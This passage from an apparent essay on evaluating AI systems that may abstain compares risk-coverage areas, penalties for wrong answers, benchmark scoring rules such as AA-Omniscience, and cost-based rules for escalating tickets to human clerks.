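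Comparing areas also takes far more labelled data than comparing accuracies. When two models give the same answer to a task, a label for that task cannot affect which model is more accurate, but it can affect which has the lower AUGRC, because one model may have been much more confident than the other. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, made 108 comparisons on nine datasets. Labels for the tasks on which the models disagreed were always enough to identify the more accurate model, but never enough to identify the one with the lower AUGRC. Even when the tasks to label were chosen optimally with hindsight, identifying the winner by AUGRC took 56–57% of the labels on average. An agent benchmark with 50 tasks is already too small to separate many systems by accuracy, so it is a weak basis for ranking them by area.

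Areas from different papers are also not always comparable. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* starts its AURC at a coverage of 1/n, the first point where there is an answer to judge, and divides by the width of the remaining range. It also warns that pooling the results of several test rounds can give quite a different area from averaging the rounds. For AUGRC, Kuboyama joins neighbouring points with straight lines, and notes that using the risk at the right-hand end of each step instead can change which system wins. The effect is large when only a few settings are known. For the three ticket settings, the area is 0.042 with straight lines and 0.072 with right-hand ends.

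### Coverage at a target risk

A user who knows what error rate she can accept can set it as the limit on selective risk and find the largest share of tasks the system can answer within that limit. She does not need the area under the curve. On the tickets, a 5% limit allows coverage of at least 70% (setting B), and a 1% limit allows at least 40% (setting C).

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that if a share μ of all answers would be wrong and the target error rate is α, the system must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the tasks, however good its confidence score. If 20% of replies are wrong, it must withhold at least 16% of the tickets to meet a 5% target and at least 19% to meet a 1% target. The screening step withholds 30% at B and 60% at C, so a better one could roughly halve the escalations at B and cut those at C by two-thirds without changing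 the model's replies.

*Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to competition mathematics. Five language models fine-tuned from the same base produced 2,326 usable answers, of which 99 (4.26%) were wrong. The aim was to release as many answers as possible while keeping selective risk below 1.5%. The main check has a model solve the problem again several times and counts how often it reaches the same answer.

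They set 23 rules in advance for when to release an answer, such as after three agreements if these come before three disagreements. For each rule, they counted the wrong answers it released in a calibration set. A rule passed only if an error count that low would be very unlikely with a true risk above 1.5%. Because they were testing 23 rules at once, they made the probability threshold for "very unlikely" 23 times lower. Of the rules that passed, they chose the one with the highest coverage and tested it on held-out answers.

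Over 15 different splits of the data, the chosen rules released 76.1% of answers on average, against a theoretical maximum of 97.2%, and the error rate in the held-out answers was below 1.5% every time. Average coverage fell to 72.1% at a 1% error target. At 0.5%, a rule passed on only five of the 15 splits, and average coverage was 23.2% with the other ten counted as zero. At 1.5%, repeated solutions gave higher coverage than a language model prompted to judge the answers, which released up to 71.9%, but at 2% the judge released more, with 80.8% against 78.9%.

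The models' own confidence did worst. It ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than chance would, but no rule based on it passed at any of the targets. A confidence score can therefore have a respectable AUROC but zero coverage at the level of risk a user needs. The statistical test assumes that answers are independent, but the five models had attempted the same 500 problems, so its guarantee may not hold. Lee and colleagues therefore rely on the error rates they observed in the held-back answers.

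Guaranteeing an error rate also reduces coverage somewhat. *ShiftGuard* (2026), an image classification project, set a maximum error rate of 5% and accepted 84.8% of 10,000 test images. It misclassified 2.05% of the accepted images. Accepting the 90% of images with the most confident predictions would have given an error rate of about 3.1%, still below the target, but nobody could have known that without the test labels. A support desk that requires a guarantee of at most 5% errors would likewise escalate some tickets that the model could have answered safely.

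### What the curve leaves out

An area averages over settings that nobody would use. About 84% of the AUGRC in the ticket example comes from coverages above 70%. If a rival model matched ours at B and C but made 250 errors instead of 200 when it answered everything, its AUGRC would be 18% worse. That difference wouldn't matter to a company that never meant to go beyond 70%. An area can also look good when a policy does poorly at the coverage a user needs. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), which measures how often a classifier misses critical cases, describes a policy with a good area that is better at 50–70% coverage but worse at 80%. A user who needs 80% coverage should choose a different one. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications in which some range of coverage or risk is irrelevant. This helps, but somebody has to choose the range, and users will disagree about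 it much as they disagree about prices.

Declining a question that has no answer lowers coverage as much as declining an easy one. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which a model should refuse because, for instance, they lack necessary information. A perfect model would have a coverage of 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 67% of the questions and Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 43%. Split by type, GPT-5.6 Sol answered about 97% of the answerable questions and 38% of those it should have refused, while Gemini answered about 77% and 8%. Coverage alone would make Gemini look too cautious, without showing that it was better at refusing the questions it should refuse.

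The vertical axis has a similar gap, since every error counts the same. Lei and colleagues prove that two systems with equal accuracy can differ in the harm their errors do. A curve for the support desk could show 35 errors at setting B whether the model gave 35 customers the wrong opening hours or paid 35 refunds it should have denied. An evaluator can fix this by measuring harm instead of counting errors, which Traub and colleagues designed AUGRC to allow. But she then has to decide how much worse one error is than another, which is part of the judgement that the curve was meant to leave to the user.

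Neither axis shows what happens to a task after the system declines it, so abstaining on a set of tasks and escalating them give the same point, as they did on the cost–accuracy chart. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to identify molecules from laboratory measurements, and notes that an expert could handle the rejected cases separately. Its curves do not include the expert's time or accuracy. That omission affects most cases, because the system's first choice was correct for only 13% of measurements. Even a target risk of 50%, which allows half the system's answers to be wrong, would leave at least 74% of the measurements without an automatic identification.

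Defenders of the curve can reply that it is only an input to a decision. The company can see from the curve that going from A to B avoids 165 wrong replies but adds 300 escalations, and then decide how much weight to give each number. It can find out separately how well its clerks do on the tickets they receive. A published curve lets a pharmacy and a games shop do this with the same data and reach different decisions, which no single score allows. This defence seems right to me for the curve, but not for the area under it. AURC and AUGRC already weight the settings, and a user who sees only the final number cannot undo those weights.

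The reply also assumes that next month's tickets will resemble the ones behind the curve. The guarantees used by Lee and colleagues and by Jürgens and colleagues depend on the same assumption. If the company launches a product that the model has no information about, the threshold that gave a 5% error rate may give a much higher rate, and the company will find out only by checking some of the replies the model sent.

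## Penalising wrong answers more than abstentions

A single score can discourage guessing if a wrong answer loses points and an abstention doesn't. Some school exams already work this way, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main benchmarks for language models should too. Three of the preprint's four authors worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which adds experiments and calls the proposed kind of test an "open rubric".

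### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because the training text mentions them often.

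Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" to questions it can't answer, but on most benchmarks guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers use benchmark scores to choose their data, training methods and final models, so they tend to keep changes that encourage guessing.

The *Nature* article gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors. Deducting just 0.09 of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

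Kalai and colleagues note that SimpleQA's creators did not intend accuracy to be its headline figure, but others often use it that way. This supports Kalai and colleagues' doubt that more hallucination tests would help. A developer whose model guesses less may score better on one specialised test but worse on many better-known ones. They therefore want the scoring of the well-known tests to change.

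### The audit of ten benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Eight of the ten come from HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, two leaderboards that combine existing tests. The other two are SWE-bench, which asks models to fix software bugs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from dozens of fields.

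The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly made-up answer. Language models used as graders can also reward bluffing by mistake, since they sometimes mark long, wrong solutions to mathematics problems as right.

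Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy. Kalai and colleagues argue that calibration error is no substitute for penalising wrong answers. A model that answers every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence has no calibration error, but a user who ignores the stated confidence still gets only false answers.

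The audit covers only headline tests from June 2025. HELM contains hundreds of tests, and some reward abstention. One of them, a test of social bias, has many questions to which the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The lack of credit for abstaining also matters less in some of the ten tests than in others. IFEval, for example, asks for texts that meet certain rules, such as a summary of over 300 words without commas, and a model has little reason to abstain from such a task.

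### Deriving the penalty

Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)L

Let t be a chosen confidence threshold, which the preprint calls a confidence target. If L = t/(1 − t), answering has a positive expected score when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. To maximise its expected score, a model should therefore answer when its chance of being right is above t and abstain when it is below.

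The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. (The preprint gives 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3, which the *Nature* article uses.) At a threshold of 0.9, a system needs nine right answers to make up for one wrong one. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading has no penalty, so its threshold is zero.

The table shows the scores for the 1,000 tickets, with each escalation earning zero.

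| Penalty for a wrong reply | Threshold | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 800 | 665 | 396 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 600 | 630 | 392 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 200 | 560 | 384 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1,000 | 350 | 360 |

Each setting scores highest at some penalty. The model is right on 45% of the 300 tickets that A answers and B escalates, so answering them raises the score only if the threshold is below 0.45, or the penalty below 0.82. It is right on about 90% of the 300 tickets that B answers and C escalates, so C outscores B once the penalty exceeds about 8.7. Above a penalty of 99, even C's replies lose points overall, and a system that escalates every ticket scores highest, at zero.

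A reward for abstaining can replace the penalty without changing how systems rank. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0, the new score per task is the old one multiplied by 1 − t, plus t. The half point per escalation tried earlier, which put B ahead with 81.5%, therefore ranks systems the same way as a penalty of 1 per wrong answer. Rewards make the gaps between scores smaller, though. At a threshold of 0.75, A and B score 200 and 560 with penalties but 800 and 890 with rewards.

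The penalty also sets how much extra coverage makes up for one more undetected error, a trade-off that users of the risk–coverage curve must otherwise choose themselves. The score per task equals coverage − generalised risk/(1 − t). For B at a threshold of 0.75, that is 0.70 − 0.035/0.25, or 0.56.

### Exams and the c@1 measure

Examiners have long used penalties like this. Kalai and colleagues list several exams that have deducted points for wrong answers or, equivalently, given partial credit for blanks: India's JEE, NEET and GATE, the contests of the Mathematical Association of America, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE. The *Nature* article also cites a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems.

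Exam penalties can be quite small. If a question has five options, a blind guess is right one time in five, so deducting a quarter of a point for a wrong answer makes the average score from guessing zero. This corresponds to a threshold of 0.2 in the formula. A student who can rule out even one option should still guess. The thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 are much stricter, since they discourage even some answers that are more likely to be right than wrong.

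The c@1 measure for question-answering systems avoids choosing a penalty. It credits each unanswered question at the system's own accuracy over all questions. If a system gets R of n questions right and leaves U unanswered, then

c@1 = (R + U · R/n) / n

On the tickets, A scores 0.80, B scores 0.86 and C scores 0.63. Each of B's 300 escalations earns 0.665 of a point, the share of all tickets that B answered correctly. A system that never answers scores zero because its accuracy is zero.

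c@1 still sets a threshold for answering, which varies by system. Answering one more question raises the expected score if the chance of being right exceeds the share of all questions the system gets right, divided by one plus the share it leaves unanswered. For a system that answers everything, the threshold is simply the share it gets right, such as 80% for a strong system or 20% for a weak one. The weaker system can therefore raise its score with guesses that would lower the stronger system's, even though a wrong reply does a customer the same harm whichever system sent it.

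### Stating the rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty to the model as well as apply it. In the preprint, a short instruction after each question gives the threshold, the penalty for a mistake, and the score of zero for "I don't know". The *Nature* article calls a question open-rubric if it makes the scoring clear to the test-taker and closed-rubric if it doesn't.

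A model that is told the penalty can adjust its caution to suit. Otherwise it has to use one level of caution for every penalty, and no model can be best at all of them unless it is always right. If the support model could switch between settings A, B and C as the penalty changed, it would score 800, 630, 560 and 360 at the four penalties in the table, matching or beating every fixed setting at each one. Kalai and colleagues use the term behavioural calibration for answering only when the chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold, whatever that threshold is.

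The *Nature* article tests whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. In this method, a model answers a SimpleQA question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise, it abstains. The table shows each model's average score per question without and with the check.

| Model | No penalty, closed | Penalty 1, closed | No penalty, open | Penalty 1, open |
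|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy (the first column), so a developer who cares about that figure would leave the check out. With open rubrics, the check raises every model's score at both penalties shown, and also at penalties of 3 and 9.

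The table supports using a penalty more than it supports telling the models about it. With a penalty of 1, the check helps all four models even when the questions don't mention the penalty, and it helps three of them more than when the questions do mention it. The improvement in the third column comes partly from a different procedure. When there is no penalty, the open instructions tell the model never to abstain, so the researchers had it choose the better of its two answers, which means it can't lose points by abstaining. Stating the rule does seem to help the models without the check, since GPT-5's score rises from 0.05 to 0.18 when the questions state the penalty.

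### AA-Omniscience

A penalty for errors is already part of a widely published benchmark. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Its original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software, and models answer without search or other tools. A grading model sorts each answer into one of four categories. If c answers are correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, the index is

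100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index uses a penalty of 1, so it runs from −100 to 100 and sets a confidence threshold of 0.5. The prompt tells models that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't state the size of the penalty.

When the benchmark came out, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. The index ranked some models very differently than accuracy did. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39% of the questions right, and Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16%. But of the questions each model did not get right, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% and Haiku to 26%. Their indices work out at about −10 and −6, so Haiku ranks higher on the index.

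A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but point out that even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a later version could deduct half a point instead. With that penalty, GPT-5 would score about 14 and Haiku about 5, reversing their order.

Scores have risen quickly since then. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the 6,000-question version with 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 with an accuracy of 67%, which implies that it got about 24% wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus had got 36% right and about 31% wrong. Fable 5.1 scored higher than Claude 4.1 Opus mostly because it answered more questions correctly. When it did not give a right answer, it was more likely than the older model to give a wrong one, at about 73% against 49%.

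In October 2026 the company replaced this set with a 3,000-question version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The page also lists Gemini's hallucination rate, the share of its non-correct responses that were wrong, as 11%. Together with its score, that implies Gemini answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and, by the same arithmetic, about 22% incorrectly. Gemini therefore scores higher than Fable 5.1 with a penalty of 1, but would score roughly the same with a penalty of one half and lower with no penalty.

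The hallucination rate can't replace the index, because this version of the rate also falls when a model declines more often. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, but was far below the top three on the index.

Artificial Analysis nevertheless uses the hallucination rate in its main ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience contributes 15% of that index, split between accuracy (10%) and 1 minus the hallucination rate (5%). The net score is not included. For an accurate model, this split can make a right answer worth less than an abstention, which a plain penalty for wrong answers could never do. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gets about 68 right and 22 wrong, and declines or only partly answers the other 10. If it answered one of those 10 correctly, its accuracy would rise to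 69%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 22 in 32 to 22 in 31. Its contribution to the main ranking would fall slightly, from 8.36 to 8.35 points out of 15. The published figures are rounded, so the exact change is uncertain.

### Who should choose the penalty

Any fixed penalty is somewhat arbitrary, and the reversals on AA-Omniscience show that the choice of penalty affects which model a buyer would pick. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in their *Nature* article that a threshold of 0.5 is not right for every use, but say it is arguably better than the threshold of zero in most current tests.

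Their main reply is that a stated penalty doesn't need to be the right one. According to the preprint, matching the penalty to real harm would be impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. Developers would also struggle to agree on a threshold if it were hidden. With an explicit threshold, a grader can mark answers objectively even if the number was chosen at random. The *Nature* article adds that evaluators should test each model at several penalties.

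Testing at several penalties seems to work well as long as the results are reported separately. A pharmacy can then use the column for a penalty of 9, and a games shop can use the column for a penalty of 1. Averaging the columns into one rank amounts to using a single penalty again, and makes it harder for readers to see which one. In the ticket table, for example, B has the highest average across the four penalties, but A is better for a company that loses little from a wrong reply.

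Reporting several columns, like plotting a risk–coverage curve, doesn't help when errors within one test differ in seriousness. Kalai and colleagues contrast making up a meaning for an acronym with giving the wrong capacity limit for a lift. Benchmark designers could state a different penalty for each question, but they would then have to judge how harmful each error is, which a common penalty was meant to avoid.

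### What a stated penalty measures

A low score on an open-rubric test with a penalty of 9 doesn't show whether the model lacks knowledge, misjudges how likely it is to be right, or fails to act on the stated penalty. A later section covers the evidence on whether models respond to stated penalties.

Leaving the scoring rule out of the prompt causes a similar problem. On SimpleQA, when the prompt said nothing about scoring, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was less accurate than its o4-mini (16.0% against 20.6%). When both were told that errors carried no penalty and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate (21.8% against 20.2%). The ordinary accuracy test had partly measured how cautious each model was. Accuracy is closer to a measure of knowledge alone when the prompt states that errors carry no penalty, so an evaluator can report that figure first and use the results at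 higher penalties to show how well the model abstains.

Kalai and colleagues think a test should measure the ability to adjust, among other things. They compare a model with this ability to a good student, who knows both the material and when a guess is appropriate. But they concede that closed rubrics are closer to everyday use, because people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. How much this matters depends on the deployment. If a company puts a threshold in its support agent's standing instructions, an open-rubric test resembles the agent's working conditions. A person who asks a chatbot about a rash usually gives no threshold, so the model has to judge how serious a mistake would be.

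The three categories of right, wrong and abstain also fit some hedged answers badly. A model may answer "I'm not sure, but I would guess Tuesday", which gives the user something to check. AA-Omniscience's grading instructions include a similar case, in which the model answers that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but names two philosophers, one of them correct. The grader must record this as not attempted, so it gets the same score as a bare "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues say they would like tests to handle hedged answers, but they keep to the three categories for simplicity.

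### What the zero leaves out

A zero for abstaining suits a trivia question, but on a support desk it leaves out the clerks' work, as the cost–accuracy chart does. The penalty rule can take account of that work if the evaluator deducts an amount e for each escalation. Answering is then better than escalating when

p > (L − e) / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer and none for escalating, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.75. If the scoring deducts 0.2 of a point for each escalation, the threshold falls to 0.70, because the system should accept a few more errors to save the clerks' time.

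Deducting even a small amount for each escalation can change which setting wins. With an error penalty of 9, C leads B by 10 points but escalates 300 more tickets, so B moves ahead if the deduction exceeds a thirtieth of a point. With an error penalty of 1, B leads A by 30 points but escalates 300 more tickets, so A moves ahead if the deduction exceeds a tenth of a point. In both cases the evaluator has chosen the error penalty carefully, but the result still depends on the deduction for escalations, which the usual rule sets to zero.

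However, a penalty isn't always the right correction. If the clerk settles the ticket correctly, the customer gets the result she wanted, and the escalation may deserve credit that an abstention would not.

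## Putting a money price on every outcome

A manager setting the penalty for a wrong reply will probably think in money. She may not know whether a mistaken refund should lose 1 point or 9, but she can estimate what it costs the company, what a clerk's time costs and what the model's provider charges. She can then score each system by the expected total cost of its errors, escalations and computing.

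### Chow's rule

This approach is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern recogniser that may reject an input instead of classifying it. The rule needs the cost of a right answer, a rejection and a wrong answer. If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering costs p·c_right + (1 − p)·c_wrong on average. The system should reject when that is more than the cost of a rejection, which happens when

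p < (c_wrong − c_reject) / (c_wrong − c_right)

According to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, a rejection has to cost more than a right answer and less than a wrong one. Otherwise, the system would do better to reject everything (if rejections cost less than right answers) or answer everything (if they cost more than errors). Researchers usually set the cost of a right answer at 0 and a wrong one at 1, so a rejection that costs c gives a confidence threshold of 1 − c. For example, if a rejection costs a fifth as much as an error, the threshold is 0.8.

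The system doesn't need an exact value of p, only an estimate on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the chance of being right is above 0.88 or above 0.96. But the estimates will sometimes be wrong, and then Chow's rule no longer guarantees the best trade-off. Separate thresholds for different categories can do better.

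Chow also showed how to work out the error rate from the rejections. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the company raises it slightly. Each input that the system now rejects had about a 20% chance of getting a wrong answer, so every five extra rejections remove about one error. Adding up these steps over all thresholds gives the error rate without anyone checking the answers. This would be convenient for a support desk, but it only works if the model's probabilities are accurate.

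### A price for each outcome

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, extend this reasoning to language models, which differ in speed and running cost as well as accuracy. Each query earns a reward, which is always negative because it consists only of costs:

r = −(C + λ_L·L + λ_E·E + λ_A·A)

C is the computing cost in dollars and L is the time in seconds. E is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if the system abstains and 0 otherwise. The three λs are the prices of one second of delay, an error and an abstention. A system's score is its average reward per query.

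Each price is the most the user would pay to avoid an outcome. If her price of error is $50, she would pay $49 to avoid one wrong answer, but not $51. The price of latency is the most she would pay to save one second, and the price of abstention is the most she would pay to avoid getting no answer.

These prices vary a lot between uses. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that an error in a hospital's medical notes probably costs over $100, while a delay might cost only $1 a minute. In an online shop's search box, an error might cost about $1, but a delay of even a tenth of a second drives customers away.

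They also show how to estimate a price of error, using medical diagnosis. A malpractice suit costs about $500,000, and two-thirds of suits follow a genuine error. A doctor faces a suit about once in 100,000 diagnoses, and roughly one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The chance that an error leads to a suit is therefore

(2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) ≈ 1/1,500

At $500,000 per suit, the price of error is about $333. Zellinger and Thomson give a figure of about $1,000 when they introduce the same calculation, so the calculation is a rough guide at best.

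The estimate also leaves out the harm to patients who never sue. Zellinger and Thomson use "user" to mean the organisation that deploys the model, and its losses may be much smaller than those of the people it serves. If a support agent wrongly refuses a $200 refund and the customer gives up, the customer loses $200 and the company may gain. A company that counts only its own losses would choose a system that makes more of these errors, and the score would not show the harm to customers.

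### Pricing the tickets

Suppose that a wrong reply to one of the 1,000 tickets costs the company $50, a clerk's handling of a ticket costs $8, and clerks get 5% of tickets wrong. The price of escalation is then $8 + 0.05 × $50, or $10.50. A reply from the model costs $0.20, plus $50 if it is wrong. Replying is therefore cheaper than escalating when

0.20 + 50(1 − p) < 10.50

This gives p > 0.794, so the model should escalate when its chance of being right is below about 0.79. If the clerks never made mistakes, an escalation would cost only $8 and the threshold would rise to 0.84. The model should answer more tickets itself if the clerks make more mistakes.

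These prices also determine the penalty for a wrong answer. The table shows the value of each outcome relative to an escalation, divided by $10.30 so that a right reply earns one point.

| Outcome | Cost | Saving compared with escalating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right reply | $0.20 | $10.30 | 1 |
| Escalation | $10.50 | $0 | 0 |
| Wrong reply | $50.20 | −$39.70 | −3.85 |

A penalty of about 3.85 ranks settings A, B and C exactly as their money costs do, because subtracting a constant and dividing by another doesn't change the order. B comes first with 530 points (a total cost of $5,040), followed by C with 381 ($6,580) and A with 29 ($10,200). Each point is worth $10.30 in savings compared with sending every ticket to a clerk. The previous section's formula gives the same penalty, since 0.794/(1 − 0.794) is about 3.85.

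The two methods agree only if there is one price for all escalations, one for all errors, and one for all the model's replies. But a clerk may settle a password problem in a minute and spend half an hour on a disputed bill. For classifiers, *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejection depends on the input, so each ticket can have its own threshold.

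When some tickets cost more to escalate than others, the ranking can reverse even if the average cost stays the same. Suppose the 300 tickets that both B and C escalate cost $14 each in clerk time, while the 300 that only C escalates cost $2 each. C's escalations still average $8, so its total stays at $6,580, but B's total rises to $6,840. C is now the better choice because its additional escalations cost little and prevent some errors that cost $50 each. Scoring with a penalty of 3.85 still ranks B first, because that score depends only on the number of right and wrong replies.

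Zellinger and Thomson use one price for every abstention, whether or not someone else takes over the query. A support desk needs a different price for each case. If each ticket that nobody picks up costs the company $30 in lost business, a system that abstains on 300 tickets and leaves them unanswered costs $9,000, compared with $3,150 for one that escalates them at $10.50 each.

### Indifference lines

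The evaluator can also show the user's prices on a chart of score against spending. She draws a curve for each system showing its score at each level of spending, then adds indifference lines, which join combinations of score and spending that the user considers equally good. The lines slope upwards because the user will spend more only for a better score. A higher line is better, since it offers a higher score for the same money. The best level of spending for a system is where its curve touches the highest line it can reach.

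Following that line back to zero spending gives a single number for the system. If U(s, x) is the value to the user of score s at spending x, and s(x) is the system's curve, the adjusted score ŝ satisfies

U(ŝ, 0) = max U(s(x), x)

where the maximum is over all levels of spending x. In words, ŝ is the score that the user would find just as good as this system at its best, if she could have that score for free.

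With a fixed price per error, the indifference lines are straight. At $50 per error, the company will spend up to $50 more to avoid one more error. Going from A to B adds $2,340 in clerks' time and model fees and avoids 150 errors net of the clerks' own mistakes, or about $16 per error. Going from B to C adds another $2,340 but avoids only 16 more errors, at about $146 each. A line with a slope of one error per $50 therefore touches the curve at B.

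For some users, the cost of an error depends on how many errors the system makes, which a single price per error cannot express. Raising a system's reliability from 95% to 100%, for example, can be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45%, because at 100% nobody has to check its work. Similarly, a company may ignore its fifth mistaken refund but face an investigation after its five-hundredth.

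If agents may abstain, their success rate on the tasks they attempted is not enough to score them, because it ignores coverage. If the evaluator plotted this rate against the model's bill, C would have the highest score and the lowest spending, so it would win whatever the slope of the indifference lines.

### Reasoning models and cascades

Zellinger and Thomson prove that, under some technical conditions, finding the best setting at every possible combination of prices recovers the whole frontier. Someone who knows her prices can therefore find her best point on it directly, and someone who is unsure of them can check whether the same system is best across a range of prices.

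They used this method to compare three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with three models that don't. The test was 500 mathematics questions at the highest of five difficulty levels. The reasoning models made far fewer errors, but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long. If delay is ignored, the reasoning models were better value on average once an error cost more than $0.20. (This figure appears with the results, but the abstract and conclusion give $0.01.) An error that makes a person redo five minutes' work costs more than $0.20 at any wage above $2.40 an hour.

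This result depends heavily on the price put on delay. When latency cost up to $5 a minute, reasoning models were generally the best choice once an error cost more than $10. At $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $100. The prices and models date from June 2025, so the exact figures are out of date, but the method applies just as well to newer models.

A second experiment tested cascades, in which a smaller model answers the questions it is confident about and passes the rest to a larger one. If delay is ignored, sending every question straight to the larger model was generally better once an error cost more than $0.10. The exception was a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B. This model did worse on its own than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, but its cascade beat the larger model alone in most scenarios, even with errors priced at $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B was better at judging whether its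 own answers were right. It had graded all the answers, which may have helped it, although it could see the correct solution when grading.

Zellinger and Thomson measure this skill as the covariance between passing a question on and being wrong about it. This is the share of questions that the small model passes on and would have got wrong, minus the share expected if it passed on the same number at random. It works equally well for escalation to people. At setting B, the screening step escalates tickets that the model would have got wrong in 16.5% of all cases. Random escalation would catch 30% of the 20% that the model gets wrong, or 6% of all tickets. The difference is 10.5 percentage points, so the screening step prevents 105 more wrong replies than random escalation would. At $50 each, that is worth $5,250.

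Zellinger and Thomson conclude from these experiments that organisations automating meaningful human work should usually buy the most powerful model available, because errors cost far more than computing. The ticket prices support this, since one error costs as much as 250 replies. But none of the experiments uses the price of abstention. Some model answers every question, so the experiments don't test whether a company should choose a model that is right more often or one that is better at picking which questions to hand to a person.

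### Who finds the wrong answers

Two other measures compare models with human labour in monetary terms. They differ from the price of error, and from each other, in their assumptions about how a wrong answer is detected.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, measure the expected cost of getting one correct answer. If an attempt costs C and succeeds with probability R, and attempts are independent, it takes 1/R attempts on average to get a correct answer. The cost-of-pass is therefore

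v = C / R

For each problem, they then take the cheapest option among the models and a human expert. They assume the expert is almost always right, so her cost-of-pass is what she charges.

On a set of 2024 competition mathematics problems, choosing between GPT-4o mini and an expert for each problem cost an average of $14.67. Replacing GPT-4o mini with o3-mini lowered the average to $2.03, even though o3-mini belongs to a more expensive class of model. On simple addition the order reversed, because all the models were accurate and so the cheapest one gave the lowest average cost. Unlike a list of accuracies or prices, cost-of-pass therefore shows when a better model is worth its higher price.

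The formula assumes that somebody recognises the correct answer as soon as it appears, at no cost. To show how this can go wrong, Erol and colleagues told a small model to pick options at random on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. With four options, a random guess is right one time in four, so the cost-of-pass is four times the price of a guess. This came to $0.00021 per question, compared with $8.07 for the best real model. Nobody could use the guesser, because a person who knew which guess was right would not need it. Erol and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a penalty for each failed attempt.

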